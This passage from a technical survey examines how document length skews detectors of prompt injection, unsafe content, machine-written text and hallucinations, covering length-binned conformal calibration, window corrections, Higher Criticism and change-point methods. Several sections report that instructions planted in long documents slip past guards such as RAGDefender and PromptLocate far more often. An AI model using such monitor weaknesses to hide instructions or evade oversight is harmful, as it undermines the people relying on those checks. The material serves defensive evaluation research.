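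The effect varied greatly between guards. ShieldGemma-9B caught 41% of the unsafe texts at the shortest length and none at the longest. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B's detection rate fell only from 84% to 69%.

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) compare short and long documents more directly in *MINE*. They took 694 short passages, each paired with a question that it answers, and had a language model expand them to an average of 4,032 words without changing the sentence that contains the answer. They then planted the same kinds of attack in both versions. They measured how often the attack succeeded in controlling the language model that answers the question, rather than how often a detector missed the attack.

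RAGDefender, which filters out passages according to how similar they are to one another, was much less effective on long documents with one of the three language models tested. With Llama-3.1-70B, the average success rate of attacks rose from 52% on short documents to 81% on long ones. Without a defense, it rose only from 70% to 76%, so most of the increase came from the filter. With the filter, the rate rose from 83% to 87% for a smaller Llama model and fell from 69% to 66% for Qwen3-30B.

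The supervised detector INDIRECT-PIA, which finds and removes planted instructions, kept the success rate of attacks at 0% on both short and long documents, so length doesn't weaken every defense. But this may be partly because the detector removed too much text. When the attack imitated a natural change of topic in a conversation, the language models correctly answered only 4% to 18% of the questions about short documents and 20% to 26% of those about long ones. Removing legitimate text has much the same effect on a user as a false alarm.

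Liu and colleagues found a clearer effect when they gave language models only the abstract of a paper, the abstract plus two more sections, or the full paper. With PromptLocate, which finds and removes planted text, 13% of attacks succeeded in the abstract, 19% in the abstract plus two sections, and 45% in the full paper. For a language model trained to resist attacks, the rates were 0%, 2% and 78%. Liu and colleagues point out that the position of the attack, as well as dilution, could have contributed.

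Splitting long texts into windows can catch many of the missed attacks, but it also causes more false alarms. Chen and colleagues tested this with six content-safety guards, flagging a text if any window looked unsafe. The table gives the average false-positive rate per document, with the number of windows in parentheses.

| Length of text, in words | 64-word windows | 512-word windows |
|---|---|---|
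| 256 | 21.8% (4) | 14.2% (1) |
| 1,024 | 30.8% (16) | 16.6% (2) |
| 4,096 | 44.3% (64) | 22.2% (8) |
| 16,384 | 64.2% (256) | 29.7% (32) |
| 32,768 | 75.5% (512) | 34.9% (64) |

These rates rise more slowly than the formula for independent windows predicts. One reason is that the starting rate of 14.2% comes largely from the short safe texts inserted into the filler, some of which resemble harmful requests. The increase to 34.9% implies that each additional 512-word window of filler adds only about a 0.4% chance of a false alarm. Chen and colleagues removed any filler passage that one of their screening guards flagged as unsafe, so the rate on unfiltered documents could be considerably higher.

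## Thresholds and evaluation by length group

If scores drift with length, no single threshold gives the same false-positive rate at every length. Developers can set a separate threshold for each range of lengths without changing the detector. Setting these thresholds requires only legitimate texts, and the method works whether the drift makes short or long texts look suspicious.

### Calibration by length bin

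The developer first sorts the calibration set into bins by length. When a new text arrives, the software finds the bin for its length and compares its score with those of the m calibration texts there. It then computes a p-value,

p = (1 + number of calibration texts in the bin that score at least as high) / (m + 1),

and flags the text if p is no greater than the chosen false-positive rate α. Suppose the bin holds 199 calibration texts and three of them score at least as high as the new text. Then p is 4/200, or 2%, so a system with α = 5% flags the text and one with α = 1% doesn't.

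The method is a form of conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use ranks to guarantee limits on error rates. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the new legitimate text and the m calibration texts is equally likely. Random samples from a single source meet this condition. If ties are broken at random, the new text's score is then equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. With 199 calibration texts and α = 1%, the system flags a text only if it ranks first or second out of 200, which happens to a legitimate text with probability 2/200. In general, the probability is α(m + 1) rounded down to a whole number and divided by m + 1, so it never exceeds α.

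The proof doesn't assume that scores follow a normal distribution. Janga and Zhan found that Binoculars scores on human text are skewed. A threshold set from a fitted normal curve to flag 5% of human passages therefore flagged only 1.1% to 3.2%.

With m legitimate texts in a bin, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so a 1% false-positive rate requires at least 99 legitimate texts in every bin. The 683 private contracts that Heimann and colleagues tested would fill at most six such bins.

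### How well separate thresholds work

*Reliably Bounding False Positives* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to detectors of machine-written text, with bins 100 tokens wide. In the paper's data, longer texts tended to get more machine-like scores. A single threshold therefore has to be high enough to avoid flagging long human texts, which lets many short machine texts pass. At a target false-positive rate of 0.5%, the detector Binoculars caught 24.1% of the machine texts in the MAGE benchmark with a single threshold and 73.3% with a separate threshold for each bin. On another benchmark, RealDet, detection rose from 73.6% to 84.3%.

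Janga and Zhan calibrated three detectors separately at six lengths from 10 to 200 tokens. They repeated the random split into calibration and test documents 300 times. At a nominal rate of 5%, the mean false-positive rate per passage was between 4.93% and 5.02% in all 18 combinations of detector and length.

They also tried one wide bin for all passages of 10 to 100 tokens, again with a 5% target:

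| Tokens | Binoculars, wide bin | Log-probability, wide bin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| 30 | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 8.3% |

Both columns average just under 5%, so the wide bin meets its target overall but misses it at most lengths. Binoculars flags short passages too often, and the log-probability detector flags longer ones too often. In the drift formula for averaged scores, the error depends on the ratio between the lengths in a bin. A bin from 10 to 100 tokens spans a factor of ten, while one from 900 to 1,000 spans a factor of only 1.1. Bins that grow in proportion to length would therefore use the calibration texts more efficiently than bins of equal width. Zhu and colleagues found that bin widths up to 200 tokens worked well and that detection got noticeably worse at 500.

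The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that a developer with an unlucky set can have a false-positive rate that is persistently too high. With 99 texts and α = 1%, for example, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and there is a 14% chance that the true rate is above 2%. Janga and Zhan measured this spread for Binoculars at 50 tokens with a 5% target. With 100 calibration passages, 95% of the rates fell between 1.9% and 10.2%, and with 1,500 passages they fell between 4.0% and 5.7%. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but these sometimes detect fewer outliers.

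Sorting texts by length doesn't correct for genre. Janga and Zhan's log-probability threshold was specific to 50-token passages, yet it flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages. The overall rate of 4.9% implies about 0.6% on the third source, product reviews. A new Wikipedia passage isn't exchangeable with a calibration set that is two-thirds news and reviews, so the 5% guarantee doesn't apply to Wikipedia alone. When Zhu and colleagues calibrated on one dataset and tested on others, calibration sets from a single field, such as BBC news or academic abstracts, led to higher false-positive rates than mixed ones.

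### Abstaining when a text is too short

A detector can meet its false-positive target and still miss most machine-written text. At 10 tokens and a 5% false-positive rate, Binoculars caught only 10.5% of machine passages. Janga and Zhan therefore let the system abstain for a whole length bin. They estimate the detection rate in each bin from a separate set of machine texts and compute a 95% confidence interval. If the upper end of the interval is below a chosen minimum, the system reports that there isn't enough text to decide. The false-positive guarantee still holds in the remaining bins because the decision to abstain doesn't use the new text's score.

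When the required detection rate was 80%, the system abstained for every detector at every length. At 50%, it gave verdicts only for Binoculars at 200 tokens, where the miss rate was still 41%. At 30%, it also gave verdicts for the other two detectors at 200 tokens.

Using the upper end of the interval makes the rule lenient when data are scarce. If a detector catches 3 of 10 machine texts, the interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so the system would give verdicts even if the required detection rate were 50%. If it caught 300 of 1,000, the detection rate would still be 30%, but the system would abstain because the interval would be narrower. A developer who wants evidence that the detector meets the requirement should use the lower end instead.

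### Correcting for the number of windows

Developers can use a related correction for guards that flag a document if any window is suspicious. To keep the false-positive rate per document at A for m independent windows, the rate per window has to be

a = 1 − (1 − A)^(1/m),

or roughly A/m. For a 1% rate per document and 100 windows, this is about 0.01% per window.

In the table, harmless windows have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a window with a planted instruction scores 3 on average, with the same standard deviation. The last column is the chance that the window with the instruction scores below the threshold.

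| Windows in document | False-positive rate per window | Threshold | Minimum calibration windows | Miss rate per attacked window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 99 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.09 | about 1,000 | 54% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3.72 | about 10,000 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 4.26 | about 100,000 | 90% |

The correction makes false alarms equally common at every length, but the guard then misses a larger share of attacks in long documents than in short ones. Only a detector that better separates attack windows from benign ones can reduce both the false-positive rate and the miss rate.

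The minimum numbers of calibration windows give very rough thresholds. With 10,000 windows, the threshold for a 0.01% rate is the highest score. With 50,000, it is near the fifth-highest score, and the true rate still typically differs from the target by about 45%. The private contracts in Heimann and colleagues' test contained only 10,054 windows.

Correlation between windows makes the correction stricter than necessary, though not by much in this example. If 100 windows have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the threshold of 3.72 flags about 0.6% of harmless documents instead of 1%. Lowering the threshold to 3.59 restores the 1% rate and reduces the miss rate only from 76% to 72%.

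A simpler approach is to calibrate on whole documents. The developer groups legitimate documents by number of windows, takes each document's highest window score, and computes p-values within each group. This requires 99 documents per group instead of 10,000 windows, and it accounts for correlation without estimating it. The threshold still rises with length, so the extra misses remain.

Fisher's combination test uses all the windows instead of only the highest-scoring one. It adds up −2·ln p over the windows and flags the document if the total is improbably high. Bates and colleagues prove that this flags too many legitimate sets when the p-values share one calibration set, even if the windows themselves are independent. If the calibration set is large and there are γ times as many new windows as calibration windows, a nominal 5% rate becomes

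1 − Φ(1.645/√(1 + γ)).

The false alarm rate is 20.5% for γ = 3, but 5.8% for a 100-window document and 1,000 calibration windows. For most documents, similarity between windows by the same author would probably cause more false alarms than the shared calibration set would.

### Measuring errors within length groups

An evaluation by length group reports the false-positive rate and the miss rate for each group, with confidence intervals. Long documents are often scarce, so their intervals can be wide. If a guard flags 1 of 100 long legitimate documents, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate on such documents is 0.03% to 5.4%.

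Even a narrow interval can miss error from the choice of calibration set, because it reflects only chance in the test set. In a single split of Janga and Zhan's data, calibrated Binoculars flagged 6.8% of human passages of 200 tokens, with an interval of 5.4% to 8.5%. Although that interval excludes the 5% target, the mean rate for these passages across all 300 splits was 4.95%, so the calibration was close to the target on average.

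*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports AUC by length group for two detectors of ungrounded answers. Across four groups of equal size, the paper's own detector had an AUC between 0.955 and 0.980, and an external AI judge had one between 0.894 and 0.968. Among the longest tenth of the answers, the AUCs fell to 0.865 and 0.803, but this group had only 31 answers, and the margins of error were 0.080 and 0.106. The paper's detector may be less accurate on very long answers, but the sample is too small to confirm this. The longest of the four groups also includes answers from 174 to 854 characters, so length can still affect the comparison within it.

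Matching removes the length difference between the two classes before the test. The evaluator pairs each positive text with a negative one of similar length and counts how often the positive text scores higher. In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) studied systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. They matched supported and unsupported answers within word-count bins, without changing any answer's text. A classifier that used only length then had an AUC between 0.500 and 0.530 across eight combinations of language model and dataset. Perplexity had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.91, so it must have reflected something besides length.

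Matched tests show what a score responds to under controlled conditions, but may not predict its accuracy elsewhere. The unsupported answers in the matched test contained deliberate factual changes. On 875 answers from an existing collection with human labels, perplexity had an average AUC of only 0.584. The collections differ in more than length, so the drop doesn't show how much the matching contributed to the difference.

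### A length score with a high AUC

A score that measures nothing but length can have a high AUC on a mixed test set. Consider 1,000 short texts, 100 of which are attacks, and 1,000 long texts, 900 of which are attacks. Within each group, attacks and harmless texts have the same distribution of lengths. The score is the number of tokens. The AUC averages over four kinds of comparison:

| Attack | Harmless text | Share of comparisons | Chance that the attack scores higher |
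|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Short | 81% | 100% |
| Long | Long | 9% | 50% |
| Short | Short | 9% | 50% |
| Short | Long | 1% | 0% |

The pooled AUC is 0.81 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.90, but the AUC within each group is 0.5. If a share p of the attacks and a share q of the harmless texts are long, this score's pooled AUC is 0.5 + (p − q)/2. A test set of long attacks and short harmless messages can therefore produce a high AUC without a working detector. Mixing lengths can also lower a good detector's AUC, as in the earlier example, where it was 0.98 at each length but 0.87 overall.

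*HalluCXR* (2026) tested AI systems that describe chest X-rays and found that response length alone predicted false statements with an AUC of 0.782. The share of responses with a false statement was 59.1% in the shortest fifth, 34.6% in the next, then 74.7%, 92.9% and 97.3%. The differences between these five groups would give an AUC of about 0.77 even if length predicted nothing within each group. Adding the system's confidence and two other features to a length-only model raised its AUC only from 0.843 to 0.858.

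Length may be a useful warning sign, since a longer description has more room for an error, but it can't be used to distinguish a false description from a true one of the same length. *HalluCXR* suggests flagging responses above a certain number of characters for human review, which would flag long responses whether or not they were correct.

Comparing a detector with length alone is an easy first check. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors of false answers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) includes the number of generated tokens as a baseline in its comparison of 46 uncertainty scores. A score that beats this baseline may still have length bias, because it can combine length with other information.

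### When the labels are biased too

Length can distort an evaluation even when an answer's length is unrelated to whether it is correct. Uncertainty scores estimate how unsure a language model was of its answer, and researchers test them by checking whether wrong answers get higher scores. A program usually marks answers as right or wrong by comparing each one with a reference answer. Santilli and colleagues studied what happens when this program makes mistakes.

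Mistakes unrelated to the uncertainty score do limited damage. Let t be the share of answers labeled correct that really are correct, and u the share of those labeled wrong that really are wrong. Their derivation simplifies to

measured AUC − 0.5 = (t + u − 1) · (true AUC − 0.5).

If t and u are both 0.9, a true AUC of 0.80 appears as 0.74 and one of 0.70 appears as 0.66, so the score with the higher true AUC still ranks first.

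The ranking of uncertainty scores can change if length affects both the score and the labels. Suppose half the answers are long, and 60% are correct at either length. The labeling program labels every correct short answer as correct but half of the correct long ones as wrong. Long answers then make up 64% of those labeled wrong and 33% of those labeled correct. An uncertainty score that measures only length has a true AUC of 0.5 but a measured AUC of 0.65. It would appear to beat a score with a slight ability to find errors.

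Santilli and colleagues found this pattern when they compared eight kinds of uncertainty score under seven ways of labeling answers, using four datasets and four language models. ROUGE-L F1, a common labeling method, measures word overlap with the reference and penalizes extra words, so it tends to mark long answers as wrong. Baselines that used only length did well under labels based on word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last under labels from AI judges.

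The AI judges also agreed best with human annotators on a sample of 450 answers, so Santilli and colleagues recommend them. These judges only had to check a one-sentence answer against a reference, whereas judges that rate general quality often prefer longer answers. Santilli and colleagues advise checking a judge against human labels before using it for another task, and warn against using the same language model to compute the uncertainty and judge the answers, because its errors could then affect both.

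Uncertainty scores can still be biased by length when the labels are correct. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how several scores changed with length in translation, summarization and school mathematics. Long answers looked more uncertain when scored by the probability of the whole answer, but less uncertain when scored by perplexity or average token entropy, which both divide by length.

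Their correction fits a straight line to the scores of a separate set of answers, û = α·L + β, and subtracts it from each new score u. This resembles the length corrections for finished reward models. It could remove useful information, however, when longer answers really are worse. In the mathematics test, longer solutions were less often correct, probably because harder problems need more steps. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line, q̂, to the answers' measured quality and use

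corrected score = u − û − q̂.

If quality falls with length, subtracting q̂ makes long answers look more uncertain again, by the amount that the quality data support.

The benefit of the length correction was measured by discarding the most uncertain answers first and tracking the quality of the rest. On the scale used, 0 means no better than discarding answers at random and 1 means a perfect order. For translation, the correction raised the result by 0.09 to 0.18 on average for the whole-answer score, depending on the quality measure, and by 0.02 to 0.05 for perplexity. For mathematics, it raised the result for perplexity by 0.09 but didn't help the whole-answer score, which already rated long solutions as more uncertain. That may be roughly right for this task.

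For translation, they omitted the quality term because they judged quality to be largely unrelated to length. They write that most quality trends were not statistically significant, but 45 of the 72 slopes in their appendix have p-values below 0.05. Most of these slopes are small, so the simpler correction may still be a reasonable approximation. The slopes can't show whether longer translations are really better or worse, because the automatic quality measures may themselves have a length bias.

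## Scoring sentences and spans instead of whole documents

Documents range from a few dozen words to many thousands, but most sentences have between 10 and 50 tokens. A detector that scores sentences one by one therefore compares texts of similar length and shows a reader which passage looks suspicious. Longer documents still contain more sentences, so developers need a rule for combining the scores.

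Sentence lengths also vary enough to change the false-positive rate. Under Janga and Zhan's drift formula for averaged scores, a threshold that flags 1% of legitimate 50-token sentences would flag 15% of legitimate 10-token sentences.

### Comparing a sentence with others of its length

In *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, Kashtan and Kipnis (2024) looked for human edits in articles written by GPT-3.5 and an older model. Their detector treats machine text as normal and flags text with high surprise. It computes each sentence's log-perplexity, or average surprise per token, with a small language model such as GPT-2. Short sentences have higher averages, as Janga and Zhan's short passages did, so they would look edited more often.

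They correct for this by calibrating on machine-written sentences, with a separate bin for each token count. In one of their articles, a sentence with a log-perplexity of 3.91 bits per token has a p-value of 0.106, and one with 3.28 has a p-value of 0.078. Without length matching, the more surprising sentence would have had the smaller p-value.

Kashtan and Kipnis write that the adjustment improves sensitivity, but they report no results without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They leave out sentences of about 10 tokens or fewer, where perplexity didn't work, and score only the first 50 tokens of longer ones. They also don't correct for position, although the first sentence of a paragraph tends to have higher perplexity than the rest.

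Matching on exact length also leaves little calibration data at each length. Most lengths had only about 100 machine-written sentences, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.01. In a 60-sentence article, multiplying that by the number of sentences gives 0.6, so no single sentence could make the article suspicious. The paper suggests using more data or fitting a smooth curve to the extreme scores.

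### Higher Criticism

Kashtan and Kipnis combine the p-values with Higher Criticism, a statistic designed for cases where a few tests out of many show an effect and nobody knows which. The p-values of the n sentences are first put in order, from p₍₁₎, the smallest, to p₍ₙ₎. The statistic is the highest value of

HCⱼ = √n · (j/n − p₍ⱼ₎) / √((j/n)(1 − j/n))

over the smallest quarter of the p-values. In an unedited article, the j-th smallest p-value should be close to j/n. HCⱼ measures how far below that it lies, in approximate standard deviations. If the highest value exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the article and lists the sentences up to that j as suspected edits.

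Suppose ten sentences in a 400-sentence article each have a p-value of 0.002. Chance alone would produce about one p-value that low. HC₁₀ is 20 · (0.025 − 0.002) / 0.156, or about 2.9, which is high enough to flag the article at a 5% false-positive rate. The table compares this rule with two others at the same rate, assuming the other p-values are evenly spread and the calibration set is large.

| Edits in a 400-sentence article | Smallest p-value | Higher Criticism | Average score |
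|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence with p = 0.00001 | Flagged | Missed | Missed |
| Ten sentences with p = 0.002 | Missed | Flagged | Missed |
| Every sentence 0.1 standard deviations more surprising | Missed | Missed | Flagged |

Higher Criticism misses a single anomalous sentence because this version of the formula caps HCⱼ, however small the p-values are. If j sentences have p-values of practically zero, HCⱼ is √(j/(1 − j/n)), which is about 1 for one sentence and 2.3 for five. In Kashtan and Kipnis's simulations, the 5% threshold is near 2.1 for articles of 50 to 70 sentences. The rule therefore suits scattered edits but not a lone planted instruction. Another common version replaces j/n in the denominator with p₍ⱼ₎ and has no such cap.

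In the main comparison, Higher Criticism was more accurate than the smallest p-value and than a classifier trained on embeddings. In another test, an editor changed between 10% and 29% of the sentences in 18 machine-written biographies. With GPT-2 as the scorer and a nominal 5% false-positive rate per article, Higher Criticism caught 6 of the 18 edited versions and flagged none of the originals. With Phi-2, a newer small model, it caught 12 and flagged 3 originals. A 5% rate would produce about one false alarm among 18 originals, but 18 articles are too few to show that the true rate is above 5%.

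The thresholds in that test came from simulations with independent p-values. But neighboring sentences are related, and the right threshold depends on the number of sentences, so Kashtan and Kipnis recommend calibrating on complete, unedited documents where possible.

### Finding where the author changes

Higher Criticism ignores the order of the sentences, but machine-written sentences often come in blocks. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, use this by looking for places where the average sentence score changes. For each possible boundary, they compute

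√(W₁W₂ / (W₁ + W₂)) · |m₁ − m₂|,

where m₁ and m₂ are the weighted average scores before and after the boundary, and W₁ and W₂ are the total weights. A high value marks a likely change of author.

Short sentences have noisier scores, so Li and colleagues weight each sentence by the inverse of its estimated variance or by a power of its length. If the weight is the number of tokens, one 40-token sentence counts as much as four 10-token ones. They prove that without weights, the guaranteed accuracy of the boundaries depends on the noisiest sentence in the document, while inverse-variance weights make it depend on a kind of average that one short sentence can't ruin.

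Document length still matters, but only logarithmically. For the method to be guaranteed to find every change with probability 1 − δ, the shortest block must have a number of sentences proportional to ln(N/δ), where N is the number of sentences in the document. With δ = 0.05, increasing N from 50 to 500 raises this minimum by a third.

If the method finds at least one boundary, it sorts the blocks into two groups by score and labels the higher-scoring group machine-written. A single false boundary in an entirely human document would therefore lead it to label part of the document machine-written. If it finds no boundary, it scores the whole document at once, which brings back the length effects of document scores.

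Some tests of sentence scores can't detect this kind of error. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) calculates an AUC for how well the scores rank sentences within each document that mixes human and machine sentences, then averages the AUCs. This keeps document length constant in each comparison, but an entirely human document has no AUC because it contains no machine sentences.

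### A running sum over tokens

In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) apply change-point detection to single tokens to find automatically generated attack text at the end of a prompt. They measure entropy, which is how uncertain the language model is about the next token. For each token of the user's text, they compute a standardized value Zₜ by subtracting the median entropy of the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions) and dividing by a robust estimate of the spread of the system prompt's entropy values.

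The detector keeps a running sum that can't fall below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k), with W₀ = 0.

The detector raises an alarm when Wₜ reaches a threshold h. It subtracts the constant k, called the slack, at every token to keep small fluctuations from adding up. With k = 0 and values of 0.5, −1, 1, 1 and 1, the sum goes 0.5, 0, 1, 2, 3. If h is 3, the detector raises the alarm at the fifth token and places the start of the attack at the third, just after the sum was last zero.

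They compared the running sum with windowed perplexity on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexity, using six older language models from the Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 families. They measured F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of attacks caught. The running sum scored between 0.77 and 0.85, and windowed perplexity scored between 0.74 and 0.83 with the best window size for each model. For Llama-2-7B, the published figures imply that the running sum wrongly flagged about 22% of harmless prompts and windowed perplexity 42%, with similar miss rates.

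A separate experiment used 724 attacks and nearly 800 harmless prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues made the harmless prompts progressively more surprising and chose a new threshold each time to maximize F1:

| Target perplexity of harmless prompts | Detector | AUC | False-positive rate per prompt | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as attacks | Running sum | 0.84 | 29% | 16% |
| Same as attacks | Windowed perplexity | 0.81 | 37% | 18% |
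| Three times as high | Running sum | 0.90 | 18% | 16% |
| Three times as high | Windowed perplexity | 0.67 | 99% | 0% |

When a detector ranks prompts poorly and attacks make up almost half of the test set, flagging every prompt can give the highest F1, so the 99% doesn't mean that windowed perplexity must flag nearly everything. The AUC of 0.67 is a fairer measure of how much worse windowed perplexity became.

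Even 18% is too high for a detector that blocks prompts on its own. But as the first stage of a cascade, the running sum reduced calls to a slower guard by 42% without lowering the guard's F1. Its advantage over windowed perplexity also disappeared with k = 0 when the threshold came from attack types other than the one tested.

Summing a signal across tokens seems to matter more than which signal is used. On Llama-2-7B, a running sum gave an F1 of 0.87 with surprise and 0.82 with entropy, while flagging on the highest single token gave 0.73 and 0.70.

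### Time to a false alarm

A running sum on harmless text will eventually reach any fixed threshold by chance, so engineers describe such detectors by the average time to a false alarm. If that average is 10,000 tokens and false alarms are equally likely at any point, a harmless text of L tokens triggers at least one with probability 1 − exp(−L/10,000), which is 18% for 2,000 tokens and 86% for 20,000.

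With zero slack, the false-positive rate rises even more steeply with length because the sum takes time to build up. If the Zₜ are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average time to a false alarm is about h² tokens, so h = 100 also gives an average of 10,000 tokens. The false-positive rate is then about 5% for texts of 2,000 tokens and 89% for texts of 20,000.

Positive slack greatly reduces how much the threshold and detection delay must grow to accommodate long texts. Suppose an attack raises the average Zₜ by 1, and the developer changes the target from an average of one false alarm per 10,000 tokens to a 1% false-positive rate on 20,000-token texts. With k = 0, the threshold has to rise from 100 to about 400, which increases the delay from about 100 tokens of attack text to about 400. With k = 0.5, the threshold rises from about 7 to 13, and the delay from about 15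 tokens to 26.

These figures assume that harmless text has the same average entropy as the system prompt. If its average is 0.1 standard deviations higher and k = 0, the sum rises by about 0.1 per token and reaches 100 after roughly 1,000 tokens. The detector would then flag nearly all such texts that are much longer than 1,000 tokens. As with averaged scores, a difference between genres causes more false positives in longer texts.

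On Alshaalan and Rodrigues's benchmark, a slack of 0.5 lowered F1 by up to 0.10, and a slack of −0.5 gave the best results. A slack of −0.5 adds half a standard deviation to the score at every token, so it tends to raise the scores of long prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the harmless prompts to the attacks by perplexity but not by length, so some of the detector's success could come from a difference in length. They claim no guarantee on false alarms, partly because successive tokens aren't independent.

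### Error rates of commercial detectors

Turnitin, which checks student papers for copied and machine-written text, combines sentence scores differently. It reports that its current English detector, introduced in October 2026, scores each sentence in the context of the surrounding text. The document score is the share of sentences that score above a threshold, and the software doesn't show document scores below 20%. It accepts papers with at least 300 words of prose and no more than 30,000 words in total.

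The most detailed error rates come from Turnitin itself and describe an earlier version of its detector. Turnitin (2024) tested that version on 719,877 student papers written before 2019, when students couldn't have used AI writing tools. The detector wrongly flagged 0.33% of sentences and 0.51% of papers. It scored overlapping windows of a few hundred words, then gave each sentence a weighted average of the scores of the windows containing it. It flagged a paper as machine-written if more than 20% of the paper's sentences scored above the threshold.

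Independent sentence errors can't explain the 0.51%. If each sentence had an independent 0.33% chance of a false alarm, a 100-sentence paper would practically never have more than 20 false alarms. The errors must cluster in certain papers. If all papers were equally long, the flagged ones would contain nearly a third of all wrongly flagged sentences. Overlapping windows contribute to this clustering because neighboring sentences share most of their evidence.

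Turnitin has also published a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%. Chechitelli's *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection* explains that this is the chance that a highlighted sentence is human-written. The 0.33%, by contrast, is the share of human-written sentences that the software highlights.

The share of human words that a detector flags can differ greatly from the share of flagged words that are human. In a test from *HACo-Det* (2025), a study of text written jointly by people and AI, one detector flagged only 3% of the human words. But about 40% of the words it flagged were human, because GPT-4o had written just 8% of the words in the test.

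According to Turnitin (2023), 54% of the wrongly highlighted sentences were next to machine-written text, and another 36% were within three sentences of it. These errors make the detected boundaries of a machine-written passage unreliable, but they don't lead to false accusations against students who used no AI. Turnitin also found more false positives in the first and last few sentences of documents, which make up a larger share of a short paper. It changed how the software combined those sentences and raised the minimum length from 150 words to 300. It still warns that results for papers of a few hundred words are mostly "all or nothing".

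The rule for labeling a whole document can greatly change a detector's false-positive rate. In an independent test, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) applied two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, to essays from before the release of ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled an essay "AI". Also counting "mixed" labels and accepting lower confidence raised GPTZero's false-positive rate per essay about tenfold. Pangram's rate was also much higher with "mixed" labels included.

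### How the combination rule brings length back

Length-matched p-values give legitimate sentences of every length the same chance of a false alarm, as long as position and genre don't interfere. A document with more sentences still has more chances for a false alarm. The table applies two rules for flagging documents to the same sentence scores, using Turnitin's false-alarm rate of 0.33% per sentence and assuming independent errors.

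| Sentences in document | Chance of at least one false alarm | Flagged sentences needed to reach 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 4 |
| 100 | 28% | 20 |
| 500 | 81% | 100 |

Flagging a document whenever any one sentence is flagged has the same drawback as the any-window rule. The 20% rule avoids it, but misses more machine-written passages as the document grows. A correctly identified 1,000-word passage would make up about 25% of a 4,000-word essay, and the instructor would see a score. In a 20,000-word thesis it would make up about 5%, and the instructor would see no score or highlighting.

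Higher Criticism falls between these two rules. Setting its threshold separately for each number of sentences can keep the false-positive rate constant, and a few extreme sentences can then flag even a long document. But those sentences need p-values close to zero, which requires far more calibration data than the 100 or so sentences per length that Kashtan and Kipnis had.
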